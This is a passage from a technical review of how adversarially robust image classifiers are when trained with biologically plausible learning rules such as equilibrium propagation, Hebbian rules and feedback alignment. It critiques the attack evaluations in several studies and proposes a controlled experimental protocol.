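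The comparison networks included an ordinary convolutional network trained with backpropagation and another with adversarial training. Some attacks limited the $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) instead of the largest change to any pixel. The adversarially trained network in the table was trained on attacks with an $\ell_2$ limit of 1.

| Dataset | Attack and size | Backpropagation | Equilibrium propagation | Adversarial training |
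|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 88% | 88% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, $\ell_2$ 0.49 | 15% | 44% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, $\ell_2$ 1.00 | 11% | 15% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10 | Square, 8/255 | 13% | 47% | 55% |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 67% | 64% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 38% | 51% | 57% |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, 3/255 | 15% | 27% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 7% | 6% | 26% |
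| CIFAR-100 | Square, 8/255 | 12% | 24% | 38% |

The equilibrium propagation network outperforms the backpropagation network under small perturbations, but its advantage under AutoAttack disappears by 8/255. AutoAttack also lowers accuracy more than Square alone, as expected if its gradients are useful. These results look more like a modest gain in robustness than the flat curves from attacks on feedback alignment do.

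The table omits AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 because the paper reports identical results for equilibrium propagation under AutoAttack and $\ell_2$ PGD at all four perturbation sizes. Two different attacks with different size limits are unlikely to match like this by chance. The AutoAttack figures are probably the copied ones, because they show accuracy falling by only 2 points at 1/255, whereas AutoAttack at that size lowered the CIFAR-100 network's accuracy by 13 points. The error matters because Mansingh and colleagues cite the similarity between AutoAttack and PGD results on CIFAR-10 as evidence against gradient masking.

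They also conclude that the network is about as robust as adversarially trained ones. This conclusion rests largely on accuracy averaged over all attacks and perturbation sizes. On CIFAR-10, that average was 58% for their network, 61% for the adversarially trained network and 43% for backpropagation. An attacker can choose the strongest attack, though, and under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-100, their network kept only 6% accuracy, compared with 26% for the adversarially trained one.

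The C&W results raise that average but are hard to interpret. This attack minimises the squared size of the change plus a constant $c$ times the margin $m$, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. If the margin falls by $G$ per unit of change, the attack succeeds only when $cG^2 \ge 2m$. Dividing every logit by 10 leaves the predictions the same but divides $m$ by 10 and $G^2$ by 100, so the attack needs a $c$ ten times as large. At $c=1$ on CIFAR-100, the equilibrium propagation network kept 29% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 5%. Unless the attack searched for the best $c$, smaller logits alone could produce that difference.

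Even the more reliable results do not show that the learning rule helped. The backpropagation network had no feedback connections, did not settle, and used batch normalisation, so any of these differences could explain the gain. Mansingh and colleagues' hypothesis concerns the feedback connections. Training the same settling network with backpropagation would separate the effect of the rule from that of the architecture. Settling alone probably does not make a network robust, since Mansingh and colleagues note that deep equilibrium models, which also settle to a fixed point but are usually trained with ordinary gradients, are not robust without adversarial training or other help.

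Later work has not filled this gap. *Toward Practical Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) reports excellent robustness to random noise in the weights and activity, rather than to adversarial attacks. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) combines the two methods and includes results for "PGD", but uses the term for the rule by which the activity settles, not the adversarial attack of the same name.

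*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, using a "predictive" method. The prediction is a label-free pretraining task and the image encoder is built from interacting oscillators, so the result does not test the predictive coding rule. The attack was a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which omits the Square attack, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 75.28% of the best RobustBench entry.

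## Hebbian and other unsupervised local rules

Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends of it are active together. The update depends only on the activity of those two neurons, so the basic rule needs no labels, error signal or backward pass. Feedback alignment, by contrast, uses an error signal to reduce the same loss as backpropagation (BP). A Hebbian network learns its features from the images alone, so it may compute a very different function from a BP-trained network, and that function could actually be harder to fool. It also has no feedback weights that an attack program could mistakenly use to compute gradients.

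Four studies ran adversarial attacks on networks related to this idea. *SoftHebb* (Moraitis, Toichkin et al., 2021) tested an unsupervised Hebbian rule in which neurons compete. *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2017) tested a memory model that descends from Hebbian learning but was trained with BP. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026) used Hebbian hidden layers with non-negative weights. *A More Biologically Plausible Local Learning Rule for ANNs* (Gupta, 2020) derived a rule from spike timing.

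| Network | Clean accuracy | Comparison network | White-box attack | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb | MNIST 97.80%, Fashion-MNIST 87.46% | BP: 98.65%, 90.55% | PGD, 200 steps, 5 restarts | random noise |
| Dense associative memory, power 30 | MNIST 98.20% | same model, power 2: 98.49% | gradient steps to the class boundary, no limit on size | transfer |
| Sparse nonnegative rule | MNIST 94.20% | BP, also nonnegative: 94.47% | FGSM; PGD, 40 steps | none |
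| Spike-timing rule | two-class MNIST, plotted only | BP: slightly higher | FGSM, up to 12/255 | none |

None of the four studies ran a gradient-free attack.

### Why Hebb's rule needs normalisation and competition

Take a neuron with weights $w$ and output $y = w\cdot x$. The simplest Hebbian update is $\Delta w = \eta\,y\,x$. If the neuron then sees the same image again, its output is

$$(w+\eta\,y\,x)\cdot x = (1+\eta\lVert x\rVert^2)\,y.$$

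Every repetition multiplies the output by the same factor, so the weights grow without limit. Erkki Oja's 1982 rule prevents this by subtracting a term that grows with the weights: $\Delta w = \eta\,y\,(x - y\,w)$. The weight vector then settles at length 1 and points in the direction along which the images vary most, their first principal component.

A layer of 2,000 such neurons would still be useless if they all learned that one direction. Competition pushes them apart. In a "winner-take-all" layer, neurons inhibit one another, and in the strict version only the most active neuron learns from each image. SoftHebb uses a softer version, in which every neuron learns in proportion to its share of the total activity. It scales each image to length 1, computes $u_k = w_k\cdot x$ for each neuron $k$, and applies a softmax:

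$$y_k = \frac{b^{\,u_k+w_{0k}}}{\sum_l b^{\,u_l+w_{0l}}}, \qquad \Delta w_k = \eta\,y_k\,(x - u_k w_k).$$

The bias $w_{0k}$ comes to reflect how often neuron $k$ responds, and the base $b$ sets how sharp the competition is. An infinite base gives strict winner-take-all competition. Moraitis and colleagues used a base of 1,000 for their main MNIST networks.

For example, suppose two neurons have weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and equal biases, and the image is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Then $u$ is 0.6 for the first neuron and 0.8 for the second. The second neuron is $1000^{0.2}\approx 4$ times as active, so the outputs are about 0.2 and 0.8. With $\eta=0.1$, the first neuron's weights change by $(0, 0.016)$ and the second's by $(0.048, 0)$. Both weight vectors turn toward the image, the second three times as far as the first. When $u_k$ is positive, the update also moves the weight vector toward unit length,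 because its squared length changes in proportion to $1-\lVert w_k\rVert^2$.

Moraitis and colleagues prove that the rule has an equilibrium at which each neuron's weights are the average of one cluster of images, scaled to length 1. On MNIST, a cluster might be one style of writing a 4. The proof assumes the clusters are symmetric and overlap little. Labels are used only afterwards, to train a linear classifier on the frozen hidden layer.

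### SoftHebb under noise and PGD

Moraitis and colleagues compared a SoftHebb layer of 2,000 neurons with a BP network of the same size. PGD reduced the BP network to about 50% accuracy on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 16/255$. SoftHebb's accuracy fell that far only at about 64/255, where the BP network's was zero. SoftHebb was also more robust on Fashion-MNIST, and Gaussian noise did much less damage to it on both datasets.

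These results are more credible than most of those for feedback alignment. The attack used the network's own weights, and Moraitis and colleagues tuned the number of steps and the step size until further tuning no longer strengthened the attack. SoftHebb's accuracy also falls steadily as $\varepsilon$ grows, which would not happen if the attack were broken.

Saturation is less of a worry than for PEPITA. The hidden outputs sum to 1, so, ignoring biases, the gap between two logits can't exceed the largest difference between any one hidden neuron's weights to those logits. Those weights could still be large, and the paper does not report the logits. Testing the network on adversarial images made on the BP network would have been an easy further check.

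SoftHebb's robustness is modest in absolute terms. It kept about 50% accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.25$, whereas an adversarially trained BP network with about half as many hidden units kept 89.93% at $\varepsilon=0.3$ in the PEPITA experiments.

Moraitis and colleagues ran two controls to find the source of the advantage. One replaced SoftHebb's features with those of K-means, which finds cluster averages, or principal component analysis (PCA), using 100 features in each case. With a softmax hidden layer, K-means reached 53.64% clean accuracy and PCA 28.55%, against 91.06% for SoftHebb. They therefore switched K-means and PCA to a ReLU layer, which raised their accuracy to 90.61% and 82.74%. SoftHebb was the most robust of the three.

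That comparison changes the nonlinearity along with the features. K-means' worse result is also odd, because in theory SoftHebb's weights are scaled cluster averages too. If the two sets of features are nearly the same, the softmax or the scaling is more likely than the Hebbian rule to explain the difference.

The other control was a BP network with a softmax in its hidden layer. Its clean accuracy fell to 94.38% on MNIST and 75.90% on Fashion-MNIST, and it remained less robust than SoftHebb. Moraitis and colleagues conclude that the learned features are responsible for SoftHebb's robustness. The softmax alone clearly isn't enough, but the BP network's weights were not constrained to length 1, so its hidden units could respond much more steeply to small changes in the image.

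SoftHebb can also be expected to have some real advantage on MNIST, because the corner pixels are black in every training image. If black is coded as 0, BP never changes the weights on those pixels, since each update is proportional to the pixel's value. The weights keep their random starting values, and an attacker who brightens the corners can exploit them. SoftHebb's update for such a pixel is $-\eta\,y_k u_k w_{ik}$, which shrinks the weight toward zero, so both attacks and random noise in the corners would do less harm. This would be true robustness, but weight decay, a standard addition to BP that steadily shrinks all the weights, has the same effect. A BP network with weight decay and unit-length hidden weights would be a much better control.

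### When a successful attack changes what the image shows

Moraitis and colleagues noticed that strong attacks on SoftHebb tend to turn one digit into another, such as a 4 into a 0. The same attack on the BP network adds specks, but the image still looks like a 4. They say that SoftHebb "deflects" the attack, because the attacker has to produce a real 0 to make the network answer 0.

This counts in favour of real robustness for two reasons. If the altered image really shows a 0, the network has classified it correctly, and the measured accuracy understates its robustness. The resemblance also suggests that the attacker's gradient is informative, because a vanished or nearly random gradient would be unlikely to produce a digit.

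But the pictures are weaker evidence than they seem. The input gradient $W_1^{\top}\delta_1$ is always a weighted sum of the first layer's weight vectors (SoftHebb's image scaling adds a small correction). If those vectors look like digits, the perturbation will tend to look like digits too, whether the network fails after a large change or a barely visible one. The pictures therefore need to be read together with the accuracy curve. Many handwritten digits are also still legible after changes of 0.3, so many of SoftHebb's mistakes at 64/255 are probably real errors on legible digits. Moraitis and colleagues presented selected examples and did not ask people to label the altered images, which would have shown how many had changed class.

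### Dense associative memory

Krotov and Hopfield saw the same effect in a different kind of network. Its ancestor is the Hopfield network, which stores patterns and recovers them from damaged copies. As Thériault (2026), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, describes it, Hebb's rule can write $P$ patterns $\xi^1,\dots,\xi^P$ of $N$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, straight into the weights:

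$$J_{ij} = \frac1N\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\xi_i^{\mu}\xi_j^{\mu}.$$

Two units that usually agree get a positive connection, and two that usually disagree get a negative one. The network then changes its state to lower an energy, which is essentially minus the sum of the squared overlaps between the state and each pattern. A dense associative memory replaces the square with a higher power $n$, so that

$$E(v) = -\sum_{\mu}F_n(\xi^{\mu}\cdot v), \qquad F_n(z) = z^n \text{ for } z\ge 0 \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

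Raising the power $n$ acts like competition between memories because it favors the one that best matches the image. If an image overlaps with two memories by 0.9 and 0.8, the better match contributes 1.27 times as much to the energy at $n=2$, but 34 times as much at $n=30$. In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, Krotov and Hopfield had described the two extremes as feature-matching and prototype regimes. Many memories each detect a fragment shared by several digits when the power is low, while at high powers most come to resemble one whole digit without copying any training image.

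Krotov and Hopfield attacked a classifier whose 2,000 memories they had trained with backpropagation on labelled digits, not with Hebb's rule. Their results are therefore about what a network stores rather than how it learns, and show that backpropagation can also produce prototypes.

For each test image, the attack took small steps that reduced the loss for the network's second-choice class, until that class overtook the first. At $n=2$ and $n=3$, the image at the decision boundary looked like the original with faint specks. At $n=30$, it looked like a blend of two digits, or like the original with another digit faintly visible over it.

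The attack succeeded on essentially every image at every power, so a vanishing gradient did not block it. But Krotov and Hopfield set no limit on $\varepsilon$ and did not report how far the attack moved the images, so there is no robust accuracy to compare with other work. The path along the gradient may also be indirect, and a smaller, speckled change off that path could fool the $n=30$ network.

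They also ran a transfer test. Images made at $n=2$ and $n=3$ fooled other low-power networks, but the $n=30$ network classified 97% of them correctly. These images had gone only one step past the source network's boundary, so they were unlikely to fool a very different network, whether or not it was robust. Images made at $n=30$ did fool the low-power networks, as expected if those images really show two digits at once.

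Krotov and Hopfield suggest running the $n=30$ network alongside a more accurate one to detect attacks. This would stop attackers who know only about the more accurate network, but a white-box attacker would target both.

### Why prototypes might resist attacks

Thériault and Tantari (2024) offer an explanation from statistical mechanics in *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting*, and Thériault returns to it in a 2026 thesis. A teacher network generates many noisy examples of its single true pattern. A student network stores the examples and tries to recover the pattern.

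If the noise is low, each example closely resembles the true pattern and serves as a prototype. If the noise is high, each example is almost unrelated to the pattern, and the student recovers the pattern only by combining a little information from each of a very large number of examples. Thériault and Tantari call these examples features.

Their attack works on the student in the high-noise case. It starts the student at the true pattern but replaces a fraction $f$ of the entries with those of one stored example. The true pattern then pulls on the student with a strength proportional to $c\,\alpha(1-f)^{n-1}$, and the chosen example pulls with a strength proportional to $f^{\,n-1}$. Here $\alpha$ measures the number of examples and $c$ depends on the teacher's noise. The student recovers the true pattern as long as the first pull is stronger, which gives a largest tolerable fraction of

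$$f^* = \frac{(c\alpha)^{1/(n-1)}}{1+(c\alpha)^{1/(n-1)}}.$$

For $n=4$, the student tolerates the replacement of half its entries when $c\alpha=1$, and two thirds when it has eight times as many examples. Simulations with 1,024 entries agreed well with the formula. Replacing entries with random values was far less effective than replacing them with entries from a stored example.

A successful attack makes the student settle on one example. In the feature regime, that example looks almost nothing like the true pattern, so the student fails to recover it. In the prototype regime, the student still recovers the pattern because the example is a good copy of it. Thériault and Tantari argue that this is why dense associative memories resist attacks once they store prototypes.

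The argument fits Krotov and Hopfield's blended digits, but it does not cover misclassification, which matters most for a classifier. The teacher has only one pattern, so the student has no wrong class to choose. Thériault and Tantari say that a full account of misclassification needs at least two patterns. With two classes, an attacker would push the image toward a prototype of the wrong class. The theory makes it plausible that the result would look like that class, but it does not determine how large $\varepsilon$ would have to be.

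A newer result, Gaikwad's *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* (2026), guarantees that the network recalls a stored pattern as long as an adversary corrupts less than a certain share of the bits in each round of updates. With few patterns stored, that share is about $1/(2n)$ for power $n$, or 25% at $n=2$ and under 2% at $n=30$. Gaikwad calls the bound conservative, so it doesn't show that high powers are fragile, but it doesn't support the idea that they are safer either. The guarantee also covers only recall, not classification.

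### A sparse rule that points the other way

Inoue and colleagues report results that are hard to square with the prototype explanation. In their hidden layers, the weight from pixel $i$ to neuron $j$ changes by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,z_j\Big(x_i - \sum_k z_k w_{ik}\Big),$$

where $z_j$ is the neuron's activity. The sum is the value that the whole layer already predicts for the pixel, so the neurons compete by learning only from what is left over. After each update, the training program sets any negative weight to zero, and about 90% of the weights end up there. Before each hidden layer passes on its activity, a normalisation step subtracts the layer's mean and ReLU removes whatever was below it.

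The 94.20% accuracy in the table comes from a network with a BP-trained output layer. With the paper's own output rule, which combines Hebbian updates with random trial changes to the weights, accuracy was 90.77%. Requiring nonnegative weights lowers accuracy for BP too, from 98.26% to 94.47%.

The attack experiment compared three networks with nonnegative weights: the network of Inoue and colleagues, one trained with BP, and one trained with a local learning rule that Krotov and Hopfield published in 2019, which is separate from their associative memory. Under PGD with a step size of 0.01, accuracy dropped sharply for BP and the 2019 rule. The accuracy of Inoue and colleagues' network held steady up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and then declined linearly.

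Their explanation reverses the earlier one. They say that the 2019 rule is fragile because it stores complete images, while their own rule stores the stable central parts that many versions of a digit share. If whole-image templates were enough for robustness, the 2019 rule should have done well. Robustness may depend as much on the rest of the network as on the templates, which would reconcile the results. In Krotov and Hopfield's memory, a high power lets the best match dominate the answer. In another network, the output layer may instead give large weights to small differences between templates, which an attacker can exploit.

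PGD did more damage than FGSM in these tests, as expected, but it is unusual for an undefended network to lose no accuracy at perturbations up to 0.1. SoftHebb's BP comparison network had fallen to 50% by 0.06. The result would be more surprising on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but Inoue and colleagues don't name the dataset in the section on attacks. They also don't report the logits. Running PGD on the logit differences, along with the Square attack, would show whether the network is really robust in that range.

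### A spike-timing rule under FGSM

In many biological synapses, the connection strengthens if the receiving neuron fires just after the sending one and weakens if it fires just before. Gupta translated this into a rule for ordinary networks by treating a high output as an early spike. For a sending neuron with output $x$ and a receiving neuron with output $p$, the update is

$$\Delta W = \eta\,Z\,\frac{x^3\,p\,(x-p)}{(2p-x)^2}.$$

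The factor $Z$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Gupta assigned each value to half of the hidden neurons in advance and reversed the signs whenever the image belonged to the other class. The rule needs no error signal, but it does need the label, so it is not unsupervised. The neurons do not compete, and sigmoid units keep the outputs between 0 and 1.

The networks had hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons and learned to separate pairs of digits, such as 0 and 1. Under FGSM at 4, 8 and 12/255, they beat BP on most pairs. This is the weakest evidence of the four, partly because the largest perturbation was under 0.05, on a dataset where 0.3 is common. Mahmood and colleagues also found that networks trained on easy two-class tasks could be so confident that their gradients vanished. The new rule might make this more likely, because its denominator approaches zero when $p$ is near $x/2$, which can make the update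 enormous. Gupta used the Adam optimiser, which limits the size of each step but not how far the weights eventually grow. The paper describes the robustness only as a possibility that needs more testing.

### Deep Hebbian networks

All the networks above that were tested under attack are shallow, and most of the evidence comes from small greyscale images. SoftHebb's single layer reached only 50.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) extended SoftHebb to several convolutional layers, trained one after another with a single pass through the images. They also reversed the update for every neuron except the most active one. The deeper networks reached 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 27.3% on ImageNet.

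Journé and colleagues mention adversarial robustness as a property of the earlier single-layer networks. Their CIFAR-10 network would be a good one to attack because its clean accuracy is close to the 84.0% of its BP counterpart. CIFAR-10 also lacks MNIST's permanently black corners, which removes one easy source of robustness. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (2026) comes even closer to BP's accuracy on the same dataset, but it adds a global training signal to the Hebbian updates. If its robustness were also close to BP's, that signal would be one possible reason.

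## Whether the learning rule itself changes robustness

Attacks computed through the forward weights removed most of feedback alignment's apparent advantage, but a smaller, real advantage could remain. To look for it, we need to know what the learning rule would change in the trained network.

### How far an image is from an error

Let $m(x)$ be the margin, the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, and let $g = \nabla_x m(x)$. The margin is roughly linear close to the image, so an attack that gets every sign of $g$ right lowers it by about $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. The class flips when the margin reaches zero, at about

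$$\varepsilon^* \approx \frac{m(x)}{\sum_i |g_i|}.$$

In the two-input network from the earlier worked example, the margin was 0.3 and the gradient was $(3,1)$, so the estimate is $0.3/4 = 0.075$. It is exact in this case because the score is linear. With more than two classes, the attacker can aim at any wrong class, so the estimate is the smallest ratio across the wrong classes.

By the same estimate, the usual benchmark, an attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, is demanding. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, and 3,072 × 8/255 is about 96, so the network resists the attack only if the average absolute gradient is below about 1/96 of the image's margin.

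Rescaling the logits leaves $\varepsilon^*$ unchanged, so a learning rule that only makes a network more confident does not make it more robust. To increase $\varepsilon^*$, the rule has to raise the margin relative to the gradient.

It could also make the function smoother, because a curved loss can rise faster than its slope at the image suggests. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, use an earlier result that puts a lower limit on the $\ell_2$ size of any successful perturbation:

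$$\lVert\delta\rVert \ge \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert} - \frac{2\sigma c^2}{\lVert g\rVert^3}.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss, $c$ is the rise in loss that causes an error, and $\sigma$ is the largest curvature. With $c=0.1$ and $\lVert g\rVert=1$, the limit is 0.1 when the loss has no curvature and 0.06 when $\sigma=2$.

Anyone with the forward weights can compute $\varepsilon^*$ with one backward pass per wrong class. None of the attack studies on feedback alignment appears to report $\varepsilon^*$, so the evidence on margins comes from theory.

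### Does feedback alignment lead to larger margins?

A training method may favour some of the weights that fit the data over others, even though the loss does not. This preference is called implicit regularization. Robertson and Koyejo (2023), in *Layer-Wise Feedback Alignment is Conserved in Deep Neural Networks*, found a quantity that FA keeps constant in ReLU networks when the training steps are very small:

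$$\tfrac12\lVert W_l\rVert^2 - \langle W_{l+1}, B_{l+1}^{\top}\rangle = \text{constant}.$$

The first term is half the sum of the squared weights in one layer. The second measures alignment by multiplying each forward weight in the next layer by its feedback weight and summing the products. Under FA, if the sum of the squared weights in layer $l$ grows from 1 to 9, alignment in the next layer must rise by 4. Under backpropagation, the feedback weights are the forward weights, and the same calculation shows that the sums of squared weights in neighbouring layers grow by equal amounts. Neither this relation nor the one for FA determines the ratio of margin to gradient.

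Researchers disagree about how different this makes the two methods. *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* (2026) cites the theory as evidence that FA's implicit biases are qualitatively different from backpropagation's. But the abstract of the theory paper's first version calls them "akin to those exhibited by" gradient descent.

The clearest result on the learned solution supports the second reading. For a linear network with two layers and more weights than it needs, Robertson and Koyejo proved that FA can converge to the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest overall weights that fits the data exactly. The proof assumes a suitable starting point and feedback that stays aligned throughout training. Small weights help here because, if a linear model $w$ fits a point exactly, an $\ell_2$ perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can raise its squared-error loss to at most $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\lVert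 w\rVert^2$. However, gradient descent from a similar starting point also reaches the minimum-norm solution, which is unique, so in this setting the two methods produce the same function with the same robustness.

The paper's convergence proofs for nonlinear networks assume that a linear boundary can separate the data with a large margin, so the margin is a property of the data rather than a result of FA. The experiments used two-layer networks trained on 4,000 handwritten digits, a fifth of which had wrong labels. Networks trained with FA, sign-symmetry and gradient descent all fitted the wrong labels and still did well on clean test images. This is evidence about generalisation rather than adversarial robustness, since the paper includes no attacks.

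Other theory makes a general advantage less likely. In *Convergence Analysis and Implicit Regularization of Feedback Alignment for Deep Linear Networks*, Girotti, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2021) found that with some initialisations, FA learns negligible components of a problem before the main ones, which they call implicit anti-regularization. With others, it learns the components roughly in order of importance. The direction of FA's bias can therefore depend on the initialisation.

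### The solution that random feedback selects

Refinetti and colleagues found that DFA favours one particular solution. This preference doesn't affect robustness in the shallow networks where they worked out the theory, because the competing solutions all compute the same function and so have the same adversarial examples. The networks' sigmoid-shaped nonlinearity satisfies $\phi(-a)=-\phi(a)$, so flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a hidden unit leaves the output unchanged. DFA selects the version whose signs best match the feedback.

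They then trained four-layer networks with 100 units per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When two DFA networks shared feedback matrices but started from different weights, the cosine similarity of their final weights was between 0.5 and 1. For two backpropagation networks, it was at most 0.01. Random feedback clearly influences the final weights, but this comparison doesn't measure how much the networks' functions differ, because shuffling a network's hidden units can bring its cosine similarity with the original close to zero without changing its predictions. Shared feedback matrices may mainly determine which unit takes which role.

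*How and When Random Feedback Works* (2021) has a similar limitation. It studies factoring a matrix into two smaller ones, and shows that FA and gradient descent can learn very different representations with nearly equal errors. But if both recover the matrix exactly, their products are identical even when their factors differ.

The selection effect may also be weaker in wide networks. Song, Xu and Lafferty (2021) proved in *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* that FA drives the training error to zero exponentially fast in two-layer networks with far more weights than data. The weights align with the feedback only if training includes regularization. A wide network can therefore fit its data without moving to the special solution.

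All of these results concern weights, alignment or training error. None of them measures how far images lie from a decision boundary.

### Optimisers show that training can matter

Better evidence that changing the update alone can affect robustness comes from ordinary optimisers. In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) compared SGD with Adam and RMSProp, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, on seven datasets, all with backpropagation. They swept a wide range of learning rates, chose models by validation accuracy and averaged three independent runs. Clean accuracy was similar, but the SGD networks were clearly more robust to Gaussian noise and to attacks from Croce and Hein.

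Ma and colleagues removed patterns that a classifier doesn't need, mostly fine detail, from the training images, with a negligible effect on accuracy. They argue that the training loss hardly constrains how a network responds to these patterns, so an attacker can exploit whatever response the network happens to have.

Suppose we add a third input to the two-input example, with weight $w_3$ and a value of zero in every image. This input never affects clean accuracy, but the smallest successful $\varepsilon$ becomes $0.3/(4+|w_3|)$, which is still 0.075 when $w_3=0$ but falls to 0.05 when $w_3=2$.

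In a linear model, Ma and colleagues showed that gradient descent leaves the weights on useless patterns at their starting values. A simplified version of Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, can move them further from zero. For real networks, they also estimated Lipschitz constants, which limit how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Networks trained with SGD generally had smaller constants. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) had already proved a similar advantage for SGD in a specially constructed problem.

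This mechanism gives FA no obvious advantage over backpropagation. With plain SGD, both rules leave the first layer's weights unchanged along input patterns absent from the training data, such as the weights on MNIST's black corner pixels. The upper layers could still make an FA network more or less sensitive to those weights than a backpropagation network, but there is no reason to expect the difference to favour FA.

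If a study trains one learning rule with SGD and another with Adam, the difference in optimiser alone could produce a robustness gap. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout avoided this in their attack experiments by training every rule with both optimisers.

### Accuracy as a confound

A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust, and networks that have learned little can benefit from a milder form of this effect. The choice of measure then decides which network looks better, as these invented numbers show:

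| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 45% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Always the same label, ten classes | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Robust accuracy ranks A first and the constant classifier last, while relative loss gives the reverse order. Neither measure isolates the effect of the learning rule. Robust accuracy is more useful for choosing a classifier, but A scores higher on it partly because A was more accurate before the attack.

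Comparing the networks only on images that both classify correctly helps a little, because the task is then the same for both. But those images tend to be easy, so the result may not hold for the rest.

### Learning rate, architecture and loss

Zimmer and Karame measured how much tuning alone can change robustness. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with backpropagation and SGD, changing only the learning rate, and attacked 1,000 images at $\varepsilon=8/255$. Their transfer attack used ten source models trained with default settings, including a learning rate of 0.1.

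| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Under transfer | Under Square, 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

Lowering the learning rate made the network much harder to fool by transfer and easier to fool with Square. Zimmer and Karame attribute both effects to smoothness. Low learning rates lead to a more sharply curved loss, so the target's gradients agree less with those of the source models, while smaller perturbations suffice for an attacker who queries the target directly. (Square had only a tenth of the queries that AutoAttack allows it, so the last column overstates robustness at every learning rate.)

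The 48-point change under transfer is as large as the gains that Cappelli and colleagues attributed to DFA-based training. If a study tunes each rule separately, the learning rates will often differ too, and a transfer test alone cannot then show whether the rule or the learning rate mattered. Weight decay, momentum and batch size also had effects. PEPITA's accuracy under PGD also depended heavily on the learning rate, although saturation is the more likely cause there.

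Architecture is an obvious confound when only one network has feedback connections or a softmax hidden layer, but the loss function is easier to overlook. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training can keep enlarging the logits after every image is classified correctly, whereas squared error has a fixed target. Raw margins are therefore not comparable between the two losses, but $\varepsilon^*$ is comparable because the scale of the logits cancels.

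### The architecture search that mixes learning rules

Hamzaoui and Baghdadi, who developed the BioNAS method, make the strongest claim that the learning rule itself affects robustness. They write that mixing rules across layers makes a network more robust than using one rule throughout.

BioNAS's search builds on the DARTS method, which starts with one large network containing every candidate operation on every connection. BioNAS pairs each of eight operations, such as a 3 × 3 convolution, with each of four learning rules, giving 32 candidates per connection. A connection's output is a weighted average over its candidates. The search alternates between training the ordinary weights on one set of images and adjusting the averaging weights on another. At the end, it keeps the candidate with the largest averaging weight on each connection.

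Hamzaoui and Baghdadi then trained the resulting 20-layer network for 600 epochs. It reached 95.16% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 60.51% on ImageNet, while networks that DARTS found for backpropagation reached about 97% and 73.3%. The 20-layer network's results under Square, transfer and PGD attacks suggested gradient masking. However, it kept 90.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker changed a single pixel, compared with 59.6% for a ResNet-56 trained with backpropagation.

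The comparison changes the rule and the architecture together:

| Learning rule | ResNet-56 | BioNAS architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | attacked | no attack reported |
| One biologically plausible rule | attacked | trained, no attack reported |
| Mixed rules | not reported | attacked |

Only the ResNet-56 column isolates the learning rule. There, accuracy fell to 0% under AutoAttack's PGD for backpropagation and all three sign-symmetry rules. The sign-symmetry networks were more accurate than the backpropagation network under FGSM and a seven-step variant of PGD (41 to 50%, against 34%), but stronger attacks with the same limits on $\varepsilon$ reduced their accuracy to 0%. They also led by 3 to 10 points when the attacker changed one to five pixels. BioNAS led backpropagation by 57 points in the five-pixel test, so most of its lead probably comes from the architecture or the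 longer training with cutout, unless mixing rules has an effect that no single rule has.

Hamzaoui and Baghdadi could have tested that exception with networks they already had. They assigned rules to the layers at random four times and got clean accuracies of 92.78% to 94.88%, compared with 94.86% for the assignment found by search. They conclude that the benefit comes from mixing rules and that the particular combination matters little. But they measured only clean accuracy in this test and included no backpropagation version.

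They also found that weight gradients varied less during training with mixed rules than with a single rule. An attacker doesn't use those gradients, so the smaller variation doesn't explain robustness either.

### What a fair comparison would need

An experiment that isolates the learning rule would look roughly like this:

1. Give every rule the same architecture, data, augmentation, loss and optimiser, and the same number of tuning runs. Choose settings by accuracy on clean validation images.
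2. Compare networks with similar clean accuracy.
3. Copy the forward weights into ordinary layers before attacking, and check a few gradient entries numerically.
4. Run AutoAttack at several sizes, starting well below 8/255. Undefended networks often fall to zero by then, which would hide any difference between them.
5. Run Square on the logits and HopSkipJump on the predicted class, doubling the queries until the success rate stops rising. Count an image as robust only if every attack fails.
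6. Repeat everything with at least five seeds, drawing new feedback matrices each time.

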